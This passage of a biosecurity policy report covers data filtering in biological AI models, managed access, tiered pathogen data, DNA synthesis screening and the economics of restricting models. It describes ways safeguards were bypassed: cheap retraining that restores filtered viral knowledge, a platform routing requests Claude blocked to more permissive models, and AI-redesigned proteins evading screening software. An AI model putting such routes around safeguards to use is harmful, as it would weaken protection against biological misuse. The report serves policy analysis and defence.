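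Retraining didn't make Evo 2 a practical weapon design tool. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* puts its score for predicting the effects of mutations at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, far too low for reliable misuse. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also rates the misuse risk from a retrained Evo 2 as low, because other public models already outperform it. The availability of those models suggests that excluding data from Evo 2's training protected the public less than it appears to have done.

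No unfiltered Evo 2 exists, so nobody can tell exactly how much the exclusion weakened the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own models with and without viral proteins. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Their models used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

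Leaving out the viral data mainly affected performance on viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and researchers scored the rankings against laboratory results, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, with a wide 95% range of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, the two models improved almost equally. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, so the exclusion affected some viruses much less than others.

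However, Maiwald and colleagues could restore the performance lost through the exclusion with less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. That figure doesn't include the cost of finding and preparing the data, though most of the relevant data is already public. Larger models cost more to restore, so expense might become an obstacle for models far bigger than these. The researchers tested only one type of model, trained each version once, and measured predictions about proteins rather than anyone's ability to cause harm.

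Data exclusion has held up somewhat better in general-purpose language models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) appeared to withstand more retraining than researchers had previously tried against such safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the exclusion would still cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. GovAI's experiments suggest that AI coding agents are reducing the need for that skill.

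Excluding data is the easiest measure to adopt because a developer needs no one's permission to do it. But it achieves little unless developers of comparable tools do the same, and most of those developers are university groups spread across dozens of countries. It also makes the tool worse for legitimate virologists. Maiwald and colleagues describe an experimental alternative in which developers confine the sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the model during training. Developers could then release the model without that part to everyone and keep the full version for trusted users.

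### Managed access to design tools

Developers can also let people use a tool without giving them a copy. Google DeepMind, for example, restricts AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* outlines a framework for managed access, in which developers assess a tool's risk, set tiers of access to match and verify that users are legitimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) lists a similar policy option that also includes monitoring for unusual activity.

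In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.8% of models were available solely through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. But according to NTI, a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites or APIs, which gives users fairly open access to the capabilities while keeping the weights and training data hidden.

A company can pay for managed access out of its sales, but a university group may have no money for servers once its grant ends, and no staff to vet applicants. Publishing the weights is far cheaper, and many scientists see it as part of doing research properly. Managed access to academic tools would therefore need agreement from the developers and their universities, and probably from the funders who would have to pay for it. Journals would also need to accept papers whose tools readers can't download.

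Someone must also decide which tools need these restrictions. CSIS wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test leading design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from similar institutes abroad. Without such tests, each developer has to judge its own tool's risks, and only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment.

### Tiered access to the most hazardous data

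Retraining a model to restore a missing ability takes data, so controlling that data could protect models that are already public. Guerra told Owens that drug companies' data is mostly proprietary already, and that she worries more about open tools and data from universities and research institutes. She supports large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that legitimate scientists can get the most sensitive datasets.

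*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed system of data controls. It sorts new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
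|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | Concerning traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Concerning traits of viruses likely to infect people | Only for approved uses, with a secure research environment |
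| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance, with a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff or software check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY platform already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous pathogen data, the environment would also stop researchers from removing the weights of models they trained there. Training models there would need a great deal of secure computing power, and existing environments haven't been used for large AI training runs.

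The proposal covers only newly created data, because sequences, like models, can't be recalled once published, so it couldn't have prevented the cheap restoration that Maiwald and colleagues carried out. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest danger to come from data linking changes in a virus to its behaviour, and much of that data has yet to be collected. They concede that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do, and that they would have to revise the system if models can generalise from sequence data.

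Maiwald and colleagues' results offer some support for withholding data. When they left out data on only some families of viruses, the model mostly got worse at those families and not at others, which suggests that it needed data on a family to do well on it. But Wei and colleagues' results suggest that restricting data on one virus would achieve little if data on its close relatives stayed public.

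This measure needs more agreement than any other in this area. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would bind all scientists, not just those with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. If Congress is slow, the National Institutes of Health could begin with its own rules. In the long run, every country with significant biological research would have to adopt similar rules, because data published in one country is available in all the others.

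### The case for openness

Open release has helped biology a lot. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey adapt earlier ones, and 58 of them build on ESM-2 alone. Even Anthropic's protein-design experiment relied on publicly available design tools. When scientists publish the weights, code and data, others can repeat the work exactly. That is harder with a company's service, which may change between experiments. Some models' scores on SecureBio's refusal test changed from one day to the next.

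Openness also matters for laboratories with little money. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) describes AI tools that help researchers combat antimicrobial resistance and find possible treatments for neglected tropical diseases, both of which heavily affect poorer countries. Most biological models are small by current standards, so a laboratory can often run one without expensive hardware. Scientists in 76 countries have developed tools, but the 57 leading tools in the Global Risk Index came from only 24 countries. Without open releases, many researchers would have to ask a foreign institution for permission to use the best tools.

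Supporters of managed access can reply that a free website is easier to use than a downloaded model, and that a secure archive could preserve old versions for anyone who needs to repeat a result. These points address the objection about cost better than the one about permission. A laboratory that struggles to meet OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind would probably also struggle to meet those for a design tool, unless a shared body did the vetting.

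Defensive research is the hardest case, because the strictest controls would cover knowledge that vaccine designers need about how viruses change and evade immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That would help once an outbreak had started, but scientists preparing for the next one would still have to apply for access.

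The strongest argument for openness may be that it allows independent scrutiny. Wei and colleagues could show that Evo 2's safeguard was weak because they could download the model and test it. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's biology filter in the same way. NTI warns that limiting access may also make it harder to see what models can do, and so harder to decide how to govern them. Government testers such as CAISI could provide some of this scrutiny, but they can examine only a limited number of models and may not publish everything they find.

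The main reply is that a developer can't take back a dangerous tool once it's released, but can release a harmless one after keeping it private for a year. That delay still does harm, especially to patients waiting for a treatment. Together, these points favour testing tools before release and restricting only the few that cause serious concern. In the Global Risk Index, about half of even the most advanced tools needed no immediate action, so their developers could have kept publishing them as before.

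Data controls might make it safer to release more models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if dangerous new data is well protected, developers have less reason to fear what others could do with a public model. Scientists would then accept limits on a small amount of data in exchange for more freedom to share their tools. This would work only if models need that data, which GovAI says is still unclear.

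## Screening DNA orders and automated laboratories

Someone has to turn a dangerous biological design into physical material before it can infect anyone, and most people who need made-to-order DNA or RNA buy it from a specialised supplier. Synthesis screening means checking these orders and the customers who place them. Suppliers can check an order whether the design came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Screening therefore remains useful after open models catch up with closed ones, and it also covers people who use no AI.

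Synthesis screening is the clearest case for collective action because one supplier's refusal achieves little if a competitor fills the same order. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace screening to a US advisory board that in 2006 recommended focusing on the point where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA. That same year, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer.

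Screening doesn't close every route to a pathogen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on new American rules, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### How a supplier checks an order

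A customer normally orders DNA online by sending the supplier the sequence of DNA letters they want. The supplier's software compares this sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes. If the order resembles a sequence of concern closely enough, the software flags it.

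The supplier also checks whether the customer's institution exists, whether the customer works there and whether the stated purpose makes sense. These checks matter because a vaccine maker and an attacker may order the same sequence, just as they may send an AI model the same request.

Doubtful cases go to a staff member, who can ask the customer for an explanation or contact the institution's biosafety officer. The supplier then fills the order or refuses it. A refused customer can go to another supplier. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) therefore want suppliers to document suspicious orders and report them to a responsible person or the authorities.

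Alarming orders seem to be very rare. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, says in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, although a supplier can only count the attempts it notices.

### Whether AI-redesigned proteins get through

Screening relies on resemblance to known hazards, so an AI tool that redesigned a harmful protein might make it harder to recognise. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry about this in autumn 2023, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He and Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann then organised a test with screening companies, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists. *Science* published the results in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein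 design tools*.

The researchers took 72 harmful proteins and used openly available AI tools to generate roughly 76,000 variants on a computer. They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed thousands of the variants. Some tools were much less reliable than others.

The tools' developers then wrote software patches. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an average detection rate of 97% after the patches. That figure covers only the variants that scored as more likely to work on computer measures, not all 76,000. It is also an average over several tools, whereas a supplier may rely on just one.

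Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous. Many may not have worked. Wittmann's team later cited a laboratory study that tested this with harmless proteins. It suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade patched software while keeping the protein functional.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the patched software could recognise the redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. Two of the four tools performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two performed better than earlier ones. On the shorter pieces, the tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that patched screening is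 effective against the protein design tools now in wide use.

That conclusion may be a little generous. The follow-up used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught in full, so it doesn't cover those that had escaped most of the tools. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make or use screening software. Their involvement was necessary to fix the tools, but an independent test would be more convincing.

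#### Fixing the gap before publishing it

The researchers borrowed their approach from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software usually tells the people who can fix it and gives them time to do so before publishing. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the team contacted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers, and alerted biosecurity experts in US federal agencies. The screening companies built and installed patches before the paper came out.

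The project also used what Microsoft calls "a modified approach to peer review". Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work, but here that detail could have helped an attacker. For the follow-up study, the team withheld the sensitive data, and researchers who want it must apply to the Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). This is a small working example of the tiered access that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data.

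The repair went smoothly partly because few parties had to cooperate. A handful of companies make the screening software, and their updates benefit every DNA supplier that uses it. Microsoft couldn't have fixed the problem alone, since it sells neither DNA nor screening software. The patches didn't help with suppliers that don't screen orders.

### Why one careless supplier matters

IBBIS has counted more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide. Only 69 have a screening process that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Others may screen without advertising it, so the true number is probably higher. But researchers IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers. The usual reason seems to be a lack of government policy rather than opposition to screening.

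A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, and it attracts the customers whom careful suppliers question or refuse. A single such supplier can undo much of the protection that careful suppliers pay to provide.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screen, and those that screen catch a dangerous order nine times in ten, a supplier picked at random would stop the order 72% of the time. If suppliers don't share information about refusals, a customer who approaches three of them at random has about a 63% chance of getting the order filled. If the first refusal leads to a report that stops the customer, the chance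 stays at 28%, the same as with a single supplier.

Even very good coverage therefore gives weak protection without reporting. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep would-be attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. That is hard to reconcile with public lists of approved suppliers, which honest customers need to follow the rules.

#### The consortium and IBBIS

DNA suppliers began screening orders in the late 2000s, before governments expected them to, partly to protect their reputations. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, gave its members common rules for deciding what counts as a match, when to involve a person and which records to keep. Its members include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI, although China has no national rule on screening. A voluntary international standard followed in 2024.

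Consortium membership hasn't guaranteed good screening. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from a historic pandemic virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped what it ordered, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Nearly all the suppliers failed, so the problem isn't limited to the weakest ones. The industry also needs outside testing and better ways of noticing when a customer isn't what it claims to be.

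IBBIS tries to help suppliers that the consortium doesn't reach. It offers a free screening tool called the Common Mechanism, which experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop. IBBIS's founders based the organization in Switzerland so that no country would see it as an instrument of another. It also runs a group that works on shared standards, because suppliers have tended to compile their own lists of dangerous sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that differences between those lists give customers a reason to try one company after another.

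IBBIS can offer tools and advice but can't make anyone use them. Zakaria and colleagues, who include an IBBIS employee, argue against demanding the most advanced screening from every supplier at once, because a small supplier that can't meet the standard might give up on screening. They would rather start such suppliers on simple checks and raise the standard over time. This seems sensible for a supplier that currently does no screening, provided that customers and governments don't mistake simple checks for good ones.

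### What the law requires

The United States has moved furthest from voluntary screening, but its rules still apply through research funding. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy to replace a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that institutions receiving federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

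Approved suppliers must submit every order of 50 or more DNA or RNA letters to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run realistic tests of suppliers and screening services. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of approved suppliers.

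An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to control what their staff buy. Privately funded laboratories have no such incentive, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

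A future president can also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on money that Congress may not provide. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts whether NIST will have the funds to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but he criticises some of its wording as vague and warns that the policy will greatly increase the work of university biosafety officers.

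#### The Senate bill

Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 January. The bill would extend screening to every buyer, whoever pays for the research, by directing the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations requiring suppliers to screen their orders and customers.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Congress had not enacted it by 12 November, when NTI called on legislators to merge it with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

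Support for legislation is unusually broad. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the June open letter that called for it. The manufacturers have a commercial interest in a law that would impose the same costs on less careful rivals, but here their interest largely matches the public's.

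#### Europe and elsewhere

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and national authorities would audit them. Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. The United Kingdom has had detailed screening guidance since October 2024, but suppliers and customers don't have to follow it.

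| Measure | Status | Who would have to comply | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued November 2026; in full force October 2027 | Institutions with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding |
| US Senate bill, S. 3741 | Not enacted | DNA suppliers generally | Commerce Department regulations |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers in the EU market | National audits and fines |
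| UK screening guidance | Published October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None |

Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so US rules could influence suppliers elsewhere. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to Americans would have to follow those rules, and might find it simpler to screen all its customers. Mehta and Hopkins think US regulation could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That estimate makes most sense for a law covering the whole American market, since the November policy leaves out private buyers. The other half of global orders would still pose a risk, because an attacker needs only one supplier.

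### Synthesis machines and laboratories for hire

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Its owner doesn't need to order DNA from a supplier, so nobody outside the laboratory sees what it makes. The 2024 American framework dealt with this problem mainly at the point of sale. Manufacturers had to report suspicious attempts to buy a machine and protect their machines against hacking, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024).

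The November policy extends control to each use. A machine bought under it may run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. The EU's proposal would also require machines to have built-in screening. Built-in screening moves the supplier's check into the machine, but the manufacturer has to make it hard for the owner to turn off. Checking the customer is also harder, because the buyer may not be the user.

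The American rule applies only to new machines. Gronvall worries about the many already in laboratories, which will keep working without these controls. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back but doesn't require them to.

#### Experiments by remote control

Some laboratories run experiments for remote customers. The customer, or an AI agent acting for them, sends instructions through software, and robots or technicians carry them out. Mehta and Hopkins warn that automated laboratories and AI agents add to the danger from better design tools. Customers of these laboratories can pay for the manual skill that novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had to learn.

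The operator of an automated laboratory is in a good position to notice misuse because it can see the materials, the procedure and often the results, while a DNA supplier sees only a sequence. It can check who the customer is and have a biologist review unusual requests. It could also require a named person to take responsibility for anything an AI agent orders.

Screening laboratory procedures is harder than screening DNA sequences. Growing cells and purifying proteins are routine in both medicine and weapons research, so there is no obvious equivalent of a database of dangerous DNA. A customer might also divide a project between laboratories, leaving each with little reason for suspicion. Laboratory operators would have to judge the whole project, which takes more expertise and cooperation than matching sequences.

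Remote laboratories can also weaken DNA screening. When a laboratory orders DNA for a client, the supplier may see a reputable laboratory as its customer and never learn who wanted the DNA. Screening then depends on how well the laboratory checks its clients. NTI wants legislation to cover resellers for a similar reason, and the same reasoning suggests that laboratories should have to identify the client behind an order.

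The November policy governs purchases of DNA and synthesis machines, so it doesn't directly control the experiments that a private laboratory runs for its clients. Sherwood-Randall and McQuade sensibly treat synthesis screening and laboratory regulation together, because a gap in either leaves more misuse for the other to catch. But the rules for laboratories are far less developed. A reasonable first step would be to require any laboratory that accepts biological work remotely to check its customers and keep records. Rules for particular experiments could follow as operators learn what misuse looks like.

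### Cost, confidentiality and false alarms

The cost of screening is hardest on small suppliers. A large company can spread a biosecurity specialist's salary over many orders, while a small one may not have anyone who understands a flagged sequence. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could entrench the biggest companies. Shared services can reduce this problem, and some screening software is free. This includes the Common Mechanism and the system in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which also works on benchtop machines.

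Even when screening software is free, suppliers must pay staff to check customers and investigate flagged orders. Zakaria and colleagues cite analyses for the UK and the EU which found that screening can still be worth its cost to society. But a careful supplier bears the expense itself while everyone shares the benefit, so a subsidy or a rule that also binds its competitors is easier to justify than an appeal to its conscience.

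A DNA sequence can be a trade secret, so a company developing a new medicine may not want a screening service to know what it is making. The free system just mentioned is designed to screen orders without revealing them, which addresses much of this concern for harmless sequences. When the system flags an order, it still has to reveal some information so that someone can investigate.

The new American policy could make companies more nervous about the confidentiality of their orders. Verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. Early reports could help the FBI notice a customer who is trying several suppliers. But many flags will concern legitimate research, and a vaccine company might reasonably ask who will see its order, how long they will keep it and whether they will delete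 it once the company has explained the order. NIST still has to standardise the timetable and procedures for reporting.

False alarms arise partly because dangerous organisms also contain many harmless genes. *Beyond sequence similarity* notes that current methods flag some benign sequences only because they come from a regulated organism. In Wittmann and colleagues' follow-up, one of the four original tools flagged too many harmless sequences, although a newer version did better. A false alarm can delay an experiment while someone checks the order, and a supplier that gets too many may start approving flagged orders without much thought.

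False alarms are easier to manage in DNA screening than in an AI filter. A DNA supplier already knows its customer's name and delivery address, and it usually has time to call before it makes anything. Suppliers could also process approved customers' orders faster for sequences they order often. Monrad and colleagues include low cost and little friction for legitimate customers among their targets, and suppliers have commercial reasons to want the same.

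### Sequences unlike any known hazard

The most serious technical objection to screening is that it can recognise only what resembles a known danger. AI models can already design working proteins from scratch, as the binder experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI show. If someone could design a harmful protein with no useful resemblance to a known one, current software would have nothing to compare it with. Wittmann and colleagues accept that such designs would make existing tools ineffective.

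They judged in July 2026 that design tools still largely could not change known hazards that much while keeping them functional. That is reassuring for now, but success rates in protein design have been rising within months, so the judgement needs regular testing.

Researchers are working on software that would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it looks like. As of July, none of it was ready for suppliers to use. Prediction is especially difficult for short pieces of DNA, which may contain too little information to reveal their purpose. Wittmann and colleagues expect that screeners will need other evidence, such as the rest of the order, related orders and what the supplier knows about the customer.

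Developers of design tools could help screeners by marking the designs their tools produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A screener that found the mark could tell where an unfamiliar protein came from, and might clear it faster if the tool's developer had vetted its users. The lack of a mark would prove little, because natural proteins don't have one, and neither would designs from tools whose developers hadn't adopted watermarking.

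Customer checks don't depend on recognising the sequence, so they will matter more as designs become less familiar. They are also the part of screening that failed when suppliers shipped material to an organisation with no laboratory. Suppliers could start improving these checks without waiting for a way to predict what an unfamiliar protein will do.

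## What companies gain and lose by acting alone

A DNA supplier that screens its orders pays for the screening itself, while everyone shares the protection. An AI developer that restricts its model is in much the same position. A standard argument in economics is that companies like these do too little unless a rule binds all of them.

If someone used an AI model to help start an epidemic, hardly any of the victims would be the developer's customers, and the developer would pay for only a small part of the damage. Economists call the rest, which falls on other people, an externality. Restrictions also cost the developer some sales, because a virologist may cancel a subscription to a model that won't discuss viruses. Rivals may not adopt the same restrictions, and then both customers and misusers can switch to their models. A company acting in its own interest will therefore restrict its model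 less than would be best for everyone.

Many people inside the industry accept at least part of this. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The statement is about the automation of AI research, though, and what companies lose by restricting biology may be quite different.

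### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose two companies sell similar models, and each model adds 10 units of expected harm to the world. A company can remove its model's harm by restricting the model, but it would lose 3 units in sales and staff time. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, it would lose 3 units to avoid losing 1, so it doesn't restrict the model.

Displacement further weakens the case for acting alone. If 80% of the misusers move to the rival when one company restricts, total harm falls by only 2 units. Restricting costs the company 3, so even a company that cared about strangers as much as about its shareholders would hesitate. If both companies restrict, the misusers can't switch to a rival, and the companies together prevent 20 units of harm at a cost of 6.

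| Who restricts | Misusers who switch to the rival | Harm prevented | Cost of restricting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| One company | 50% | 5 | 3 |
| One company | None | 10 | 3 |
| Both companies | None, since both are restricted | 20 | 6 |

Acting alone is worth it for society once fewer than 70% of misusers switch, but the company still spends 3 units to save 1. If courts held each company liable for 40% of the harm done with its model, restricting would save it 4 units, more than the 3 it spends, and it would restrict whatever its rival did.

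Liability also gives the rival a reason to follow, because it would bear part of the harm that moves to its model. That model would now do 18 units of harm, its own 10 plus the 8 that moved, and the rival would bear 40% of that, or 7.2 units. If companies bore between about 17% and 30% of the harm, neither would want to restrict first, but each would restrict if it expected the other to.

The cost estimate of 3 units may be too high for biology. Fable 5's filters triggered in only a small share of sessions, so most customers lost little or nothing. If restricting cost half a unit, a company that bore a tenth of the harm would do it voluntarily. This probably helps explain why several companies filter biology though no law requires it. The economic argument is stronger for measures that affect every customer, such as holding back a whole model.

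Nobody has published an estimate of how many misusers switch to another model when one blocks them. The case of the platform that sent requests blocked by Claude to more permissive models suggests that the share is high among skilled and persistent users, though a novice might give up.

### Mistakes, weak links and races

The example assumes that both companies know how much harm their models do. In practice they have to guess, and *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why acting on separate guesses is dangerous even when everyone means well. In one imagined case, scientists have accidentally made a virus more transmissible. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but the most optimistic one disagrees and mentions the finding at a conference, which settles the matter for the whole group.

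Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%.

That figure holds only if the developers make their mistakes independently. Real developers share testers and methods, so their errors tend to coincide, and if they always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 10%. The curse also matters much less when a company can undo its decision, but it can't undo publishing a model's weights.

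Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation give weight to what the whole group would decide. If the five developers followed a majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong, and the chance of a bad release would fall below 1%. If release instead required unanimous consent, the same 10% error rate would create a 41% chance that at least one developer wrongly blocked a safe and useful model. The curse is therefore a reason to pool judgement, but not necessarily to defer to the most cautious developer.

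#### The lowest stretch of wall

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the lowest stretch determines how well the wall protects everyone. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good. A vaccine is closer to the opposite, a best-shot good, where one party's success is enough.

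When an attacker can choose freely among models, safeguards resemble the sea wall, because the least guarded model determines how much protection there is. SecureBio's tests showed that open-weight models refuse far fewer dangerous questions than the strictest closed model. Making the closed model even stricter would do little to stop an attacker who can use the others. The leading companies might do more good by giving their weaker competitors a classifier. The comparison isn't exact, though, since some attackers never find the permissive models, and a permissive model weakens protection only if it's also capable.

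Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest-link goods. If the landowners are alike, nobody gains by neglecting their wall, because their own land floods too. But a lax AI developer isn't the first to suffer the harm and may even gain customers, so the externality returns.

#### Racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models teams competing to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. Each team also has a level of "enmity", which is how much worse it considers a rival's safe victory than its own.

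Teams cut more corners when enmity between them is high, and extra teams can add to the danger. Teams take more care when ability matters much more than the speed gained from carelessness, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins. Surprisingly, information about rivals can increase the danger, because a team that can see a rival just behind it knows it could lose the race by being cautious.

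This result somewhat complicates the case for more openness, since developers publish test scores with every release. But the model leaves out binding agreements, and developers would need information about each other to check compliance. It also assumes one race with one winner, whereas companies that sell biology assistance compete again every few months and can add safeguards between rounds. The model therefore fits a rush to build superhuman AI better than it fits misuse.

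Enmity is easy to find in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes stopping AI development partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. That belief may be right, but in the model it makes a developer less careful.

### Why a company might restrict anyway

Amodei also makes the best-known case against this gloomy view, describing a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and recruits join because of it, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

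In the worked example, suppose the rival might copy a company that restricts first. If it does, the two companies prevent 20 units of harm at a cost of 6, and if it doesn't, the first company prevents 2 at a cost of 3. Going first benefits society on average if the chance of being copied is above one in 15. Heavy displacement therefore isn't a good reason to do nothing, unless the rival is almost certain not to copy.

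Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google published theirs within eight months. But the British government had also asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the effect of Anthropic's example is hard to separate from the effect of that request. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the access that employees have, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

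The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic also draws rivals into a faster race for capability, and that its best practices are still inadequate, so rivals could copy them perfectly and still not be safe.

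#### Reputation and customers

A company whose model had contributed to mass deaths would lose customers, staff and political support. It may therefore bear much more than a tenth of the harm. But it would suffer these losses only if investigators traced the attack to its model, which would be difficult if the attacker had used several models.

Customers readily pay for safety that protects them, such as confidentiality and accurate answers. A drug company has much less reason to pay extra so that a stranger can't misuse the same model. Sometimes customers ask for less protection, as Anthropic's business customers did when they objected to its data-retention rule.

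#### Liability and insurance

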